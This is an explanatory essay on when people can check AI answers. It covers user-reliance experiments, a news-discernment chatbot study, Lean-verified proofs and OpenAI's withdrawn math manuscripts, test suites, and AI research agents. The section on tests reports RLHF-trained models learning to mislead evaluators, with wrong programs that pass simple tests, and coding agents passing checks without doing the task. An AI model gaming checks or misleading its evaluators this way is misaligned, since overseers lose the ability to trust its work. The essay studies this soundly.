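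Whether access to a faulty assistant helped people depended on how well they could do alone. In the first experiment, an assistant that was wrong half the time raised average accuracy from 46% to 51%. In the third, people who received payment and feedback solved 63% of problems with access to such an assistant and 64% without it.

In the second experiment, with 485 people, a 30-second limit per problem made people less accurate with or without the assistant. It did not clearly change how well they distinguished right advice from wrong.

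### When the user lacks the skill

Shaw and Nave's participants had most of the necessary knowledge before they began, so their experiments show that people fail to use competence they have. The experiments offer much less evidence about people who lack that competence, such as the metformin patient. She has no check as simple as adding the prices of a bat and a ball, and paying her to find a mistake in the recommended dose would not teach her how her kidneys handle the drug.

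People who scored one standard deviation higher on a two-minute intelligence test had about a quarter of the odds of following a wrong answer after consulting the assistant. Need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking, did not clearly predict this, although people who scored higher on it consulted the assistant less. Yazan and colleagues found that people who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. The questions in that study were about facts, so this knowledge may have helped people decide when to check an answer rather than helped them judge the answer itself.

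Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Bean and colleagues that is closer to the patient's situation. Members of the public used language models to identify the condition in each of ten medical scenarios and decide what to do about it. These participants did worse than the models alone, and no better than people who used their ordinary resources. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that such failures can arise from the exchange between user and model as well as from the model's mistakes. A user might leave out an important symptom or fail to recognise a correct suggestion among several.

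None of the experiments described in this section directly tested the competence version of the asymmetry, which would require giving novices and specialists the same faulty reasoning and recording both whether they checked it and what they found. Irons and colleagues recruited members of the public and suggest that professional data curators might be less willing to accept a model's explanations.

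### A month of help with the news

Using an AI may also affect people's ability to check things without it. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news headlines and their images were real or AI-generated. In each session, participants first gave their opinion and then discussed it with a chatbot, which looked for evidence online and tried to change their minds if they were wrong. Afterwards they judged new items without help.

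Accuracy rose by an average of 21% while people had the chatbot. Accuracy on the new items that followed was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start, mainly because people became worse at spotting fakes. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* puts the decline at 15 percentage points and reports that about a quarter of participants felt they were improving while their performance fell.

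The decline does not establish that people had permanently lost skill at recognising fakes. Participants also made unaided judgements at the start of each session, before talking to the chatbot, and the accuracy of these did not change significantly over the month. The decline may instead have happened because people were tired after a long conversation, or made less effort once they were used to having help.

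The study also used only four new items per person in each test after a conversation, and it had no comparison group that judged news for a month without the chatbot.

In an earlier study by the same group, *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (2025), 80 participants went from about 60% accuracy to 90% with the chatbot's help, then returned to 60% on new items without it. Hearing the chatbot's reasons did not teach people to judge the news in either study, but only the longer one suggests that it made their judgment worse.

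Neither result measures people's ability to catch the chatbot's mistakes. Before the month-long study, the researchers tested the system on 55 items and removed the six it misclassified, so participants had good reason to trust it on the rest. The danger would come later, if the chatbot misclassified a fake as real and participants had become less able to recognise fakes themselves. Bainbridge had a similar worry about plant operators.

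According to MIT News, people did better on their own later when the chatbot had asked guiding questions instead of giving direct answers, although the questions could slow them down at the time. This is a correlation, and people who were already good at spotting fakes may have had different conversations with the chatbot from the start.

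## When inferences are easy to check and facts are hard, 2024 to 2026

Some machine-generated inferences are easy to check even for a user who could not have produced them. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,051. By hand, she could divide 8,051 by each prime in turn, and would succeed on her 23rd attempt, with 83. If the chatbot answers "83 and 97", she can confirm it with one multiplication.

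The difference in difficulty between factoring a number and checking its factors grows quickly with the size of the number. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, considers the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering the primes is practically impossible, but checking them takes a split second, and internet security depends on this difference.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem. The pair 83 and 97 is a certificate that 8,051 is not prime, because multiplying them gives 8,051. A school timetable without clashes is a certificate that such a timetable exists, because anyone can check that no teacher has to be in two rooms at once. Some problems in NP can also be solved quickly,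 but no one knows whether all of them can.

The definition guarantees a certificate only for "yes" answers. If a chatbot concludes that every possible timetable has a clash, there may be no short proof of it.

With a good certificate, a user can tell which answers are right, so she does not have to monitor the aid's reliability. Fok and Weld's imagined aid was right only 10% of the time. If it made independent attempts at the same problem, she would need ten attempts on average to get a right answer, and 44 would give her a 99% chance of at least one.

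### What makes a task easy to check

In a 2025 post, Wei compared the work of verifying a solution with the work of finding it. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, while checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Some claims are harder to verify than to make. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. The essay might contain only stored facts, so ordering tasks this way does not separate facts from inferences.

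One of Wei's examples is less convincing. He says any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works, although engineers need years to build it. A layperson can post a photograph and see it appear, but cannot see whether the site stores passwords safely.

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify:

- people agree on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes a few seconds;
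- one can check many solutions at once;
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution;
- one can rank solutions by quality, not just pass or fail them.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. A user checking one answer doesn't need to check thousands at once or rank them, as training does. But she still needs people to agree on what is right, and a check with a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate.

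If Wei is right, models will improve fastest on the tasks their users can check most easily, and a growing share of their remaining mistakes will be ones users cannot catch.

Wei also notes that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing in advance. For example, someone with an answer key can check the solution to a competition problem without any mathematical skill. They compare the answer with a stored fact instead of checking the inference, much as they would check a maximum dose against a drug label.

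### Proofs that a computer can check

A new theorem has no answer key, so a reader normally has to check its proof by following the whole chain of inferences. When OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it said that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI believed after expert feedback that at least five of the attempts were probably correct, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

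A proof assistant makes this check mechanical. In Lean, a widely used one, an author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms, the definitions and previously proved theorems. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry", but Lean marks the gap, so others can search for it. In August 2026, OpenAI published Lean proofs of ten results, and Quartz (2026) reported that they contained no "sorry". Anyone with a computer can rerun the check without understanding the argument or trusting the model that produced it.

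Most of the extra work is in the translation. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports OpenAI's figures for its proposed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. The model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17, about a fifth as long.

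A person must still judge whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes and so no exceptions. A mistranslation can be much harder to notice. For the whole numbers starting at zero, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so a theorem that uses subtraction carelessly may be about different quantities from the ones its author intended. Finding such a mistake takes knowledge of both Lean and the subject, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so the reader has less to examine.

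### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI announced the release of 722 manuscripts of results from an unreleased model. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean formalisation could contain issues.

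The warning soon proved justified. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three the day after their release. It also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to correcting an outdated citation. This kind of sign error would make a formal proof fail verification.

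About 42% of the main results, roughly 156 of 372, had a Lean formalisation. The other 216 or so depend on human readers, who are scarce. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had been through Lean. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. In the same article, Melissa Lee of Monash University says a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

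The formalised results had been only partly checked. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* adds that a Lean proof does not establish that a result is new or important.

The model reportedly made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or about 9%, which is close to the success rate of the aid that is right one time in ten. The thousands of failures do not matter to a reader checking a result that has a Lean proof, provided the formal statement faithfully expresses the result. For other results, she has to rely on whatever process OpenAI used to separate successes from failures.

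### Tests as partial checks

Programmers usually check software by running tests, each of which gives the program an input and compares its output with the expected output. Running a test takes little effort or skill, but it covers only one input. A program that adds two numbers of up to nine digits has about a billion billion possible inputs. If a bug affects 1% of inputs, 34 randomly chosen tests have a 29% chance of revealing it, and about 300 tests have a 95% chance.

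Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores AI systems' software repairs by running tests, found tests that did this. A test might, for example, require particular wording in an error message that the task never specified. A user who threw away every program that failed would lose some good ones.

Training a model to pass the check creates a further problem. *The Verification Horizon and the Anchor That Doesn't Move* (2026), a commentary on a paper by the Qwen team, explains that as a coding agent becomes more capable, it also gets better at passing checks without doing the task. Checks therefore have to change as the agent improves.

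Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how such training affects the people who check the answers. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model to produce outputs that people approve of, usually with a program that imitates their judgements. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program the model wrote was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Another 35 people had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage, with the passage in front of them.

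| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Answers about a passage, with a reward based on judgements of that task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers about a passage, with a reward based on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |

The share of wrong programs that the students caught fell from about 70% to 52% after the model's training, although they spent slightly longer on each program. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests, while those from the original model typically failed the first. In one example, a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's. If the evaluator had chosen three of the benchmark's tests at random, the program would have passed all three about 2% of the time. But evaluators tended to write simple tests, and Wen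 and colleagues had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

The other task shows that an available record can be of little use when there is too little time to read it. The passage contained everything needed to answer the question, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or pieces of words. Reading a whole passage would take roughly 15 minutes, five times as long as evaluators had.

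Later work has weakened the conclusion about training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the program assigning rewards for the passage questions was never given the passages. The model received only the opening of each passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases was not enough to determine the answer. It learned to be persuasive because it could hardly learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two passage settings with the full text and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. The evaluators in the original study did accept more wrong answers from its trained models, but that is weak evidence about the effects of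 ordinary training.

### Experts who had already done the work

Neither a test nor a proof assistant can settle whether a piece of research is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) treated people who had spent months on the same question as the best available judges. They gave the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

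The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including debugging rented computers and running hundreds of experiments, but they were weak at judging what the experiments established. One agent tested a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could be useful. Its reviewer called this "a huge leap". A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

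This pattern fits Wei's law, because an agent can check whether its code runs but not whether its conclusions would satisfy a specialist. It also shows how much effort a skilled check can require. The reviewers could judge the work in detail because they had already spent months trying to answer the question themselves.

The evidence covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that a machine had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Ordinary peer review avoids some of these problems but is far from reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them.

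### Critics and second opinions

If skilled reviewers are scarce, another model might help a person find errors. Wen and colleagues cite several attempts at this, including McAleese and colleagues' *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), but note that most such methods had not been tested on subtle, misleading errors.

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study could send their drafts to AI reviewers. The reviewers raised many of the complaints that the human experts later made, such as the use of hand-picked examples, but listed them alongside a lot of minor ones. In response, the agents added caveats rather than rethinking the research. A person who could tell which complaints were serious might have made better use of the same reviews.

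The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, and it is unknown how often this one would reject a good paper. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave too much weight to this more favorable verdict.

A critic's objections are often easier to check than its approval. If the critic says that a program crashes when given an empty list, the user can run the program on an empty list and see, without having to trust the critic. If the critic reports that it found no errors, the user has to know how many it usually misses.

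A second model's agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right if that model would also have accepted a wrong one. It is stronger evidence when the second model works without seeing the first one's answer and has something the first one lacked, such as the original document or the results of running the code. A copy of the same model, asked to check the earlier reasoning, may repeat the mistake. Two of the withdrawn mathematics manuscripts used the same faulty construction, so neither could have confirmed the other.

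Better models may also make errors that are harder for other models to catch. According to a summary on OKX, Yefan Zhou, Austin Xu and colleagues found that weak models made obvious mistakes, while strong ones produced elegant solutions that were wrong. They also found that larger models were sometimes only slightly better at checking than smaller ones. A critic that did well on older models' mistakes may therefore miss more of the mistakes that newer models make.

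### Facts that are hard to confirm

Outsiders could rerun the October release's formalised proofs in Lean, but some facts about the release were harder to check. They could not confirm OpenAI's statement that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland advised treating this claim as unverified until OpenAI released the model and others could replicate the results. OpenAI presumably has logs that would confirm or refute the claim in minutes, but they are secret, and Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs.

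Other facts were contested, including who discovered the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit, relying on OpenAI's statement, while Infobae's account credits outside experts. A reader checking a chatbot's answer could find that one page supports it and the other contradicts it. Both accounts may be partly right, since two groups can find the same mistake.

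Even the number of manuscripts changed, from 722 on 6 October to 719 after the withdrawals. A person who checked an answer of 722 against the latest version of the repository might wrongly reject a correct statement about the original release. Someone checking a fact like this needs a record from the date the claim refers to.

Claims that something has never happened are hard to check for the same reason as the claim that no timetable exists. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom's website listed the problems as "open", but Bloom explained in The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* that this meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Checking the announcement against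 the website would not have revealed the error.

One paper is enough to show that a problem has been solved, but failing to find one does not rule out a solution. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an old solution exists. If a search would find it 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 5%. If the literature is scattered and the search would find it only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 15%. The searcher therefore has to know how likely her search was to find a solution, which may take as much expertise as judging a proof.

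A similar dispute followed OpenAI's release of ten results in August 2026. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". In a Scientific American article, the mathematician Fournier-Facio pointed to two earlier papers as evidence that work on one of the problems, the soficity problem in group theory, had not stalled. A computer had checked every step of the new proofs, but it could not check OpenAI's claim about the history of the problems.

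Claims of absence are easier to check against a complete record. If staff write down every dose, a nurse can read the drug chart to confirm that a patient has received no metformin today. Bloom's list could not be used this way because it recorded only what one person knew.

### Claims with and without an accessible test

These cases suggest that it is more useful to divide answers by whether the user has an accessible, independent test than by whether they are stored facts or inferences. A test is independent if its result depends on neither the aid being checked nor a source that shares the aid's mistake. It is accessible if the user can carry it out and understand the result with the time, skill and records she has.

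| | Accessible independent test | No accessible independent test |
|---|---|---|
| Stored fact | The maximum dose printed on a drug label | How many prompts OpenAI used for a manuscript |
| Machine-generated inference | The factors of 8,051 | The metformin patient's dose, if she has only the American summary |

The division is a matter of degree, because tests can miss errors or reject correct work. It also depends on the person, as demonstrability does. A Lean proof is a good test for a mathematician who can read the formal statement, but someone who can't read it learns only that the computer has verified some theorem.

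Inferences may still be harder to check on average, because people usually record facts so that others can consult them, whereas a user often has no way to test an inference made for her. But this isn't always true, since factorizations and formal proofs are easy to check, and facts are hard to check when logs are secret or lists are incomplete. A claim can also become testable and still be an inference, as a proof does when someone translates it faithfully into Lean.
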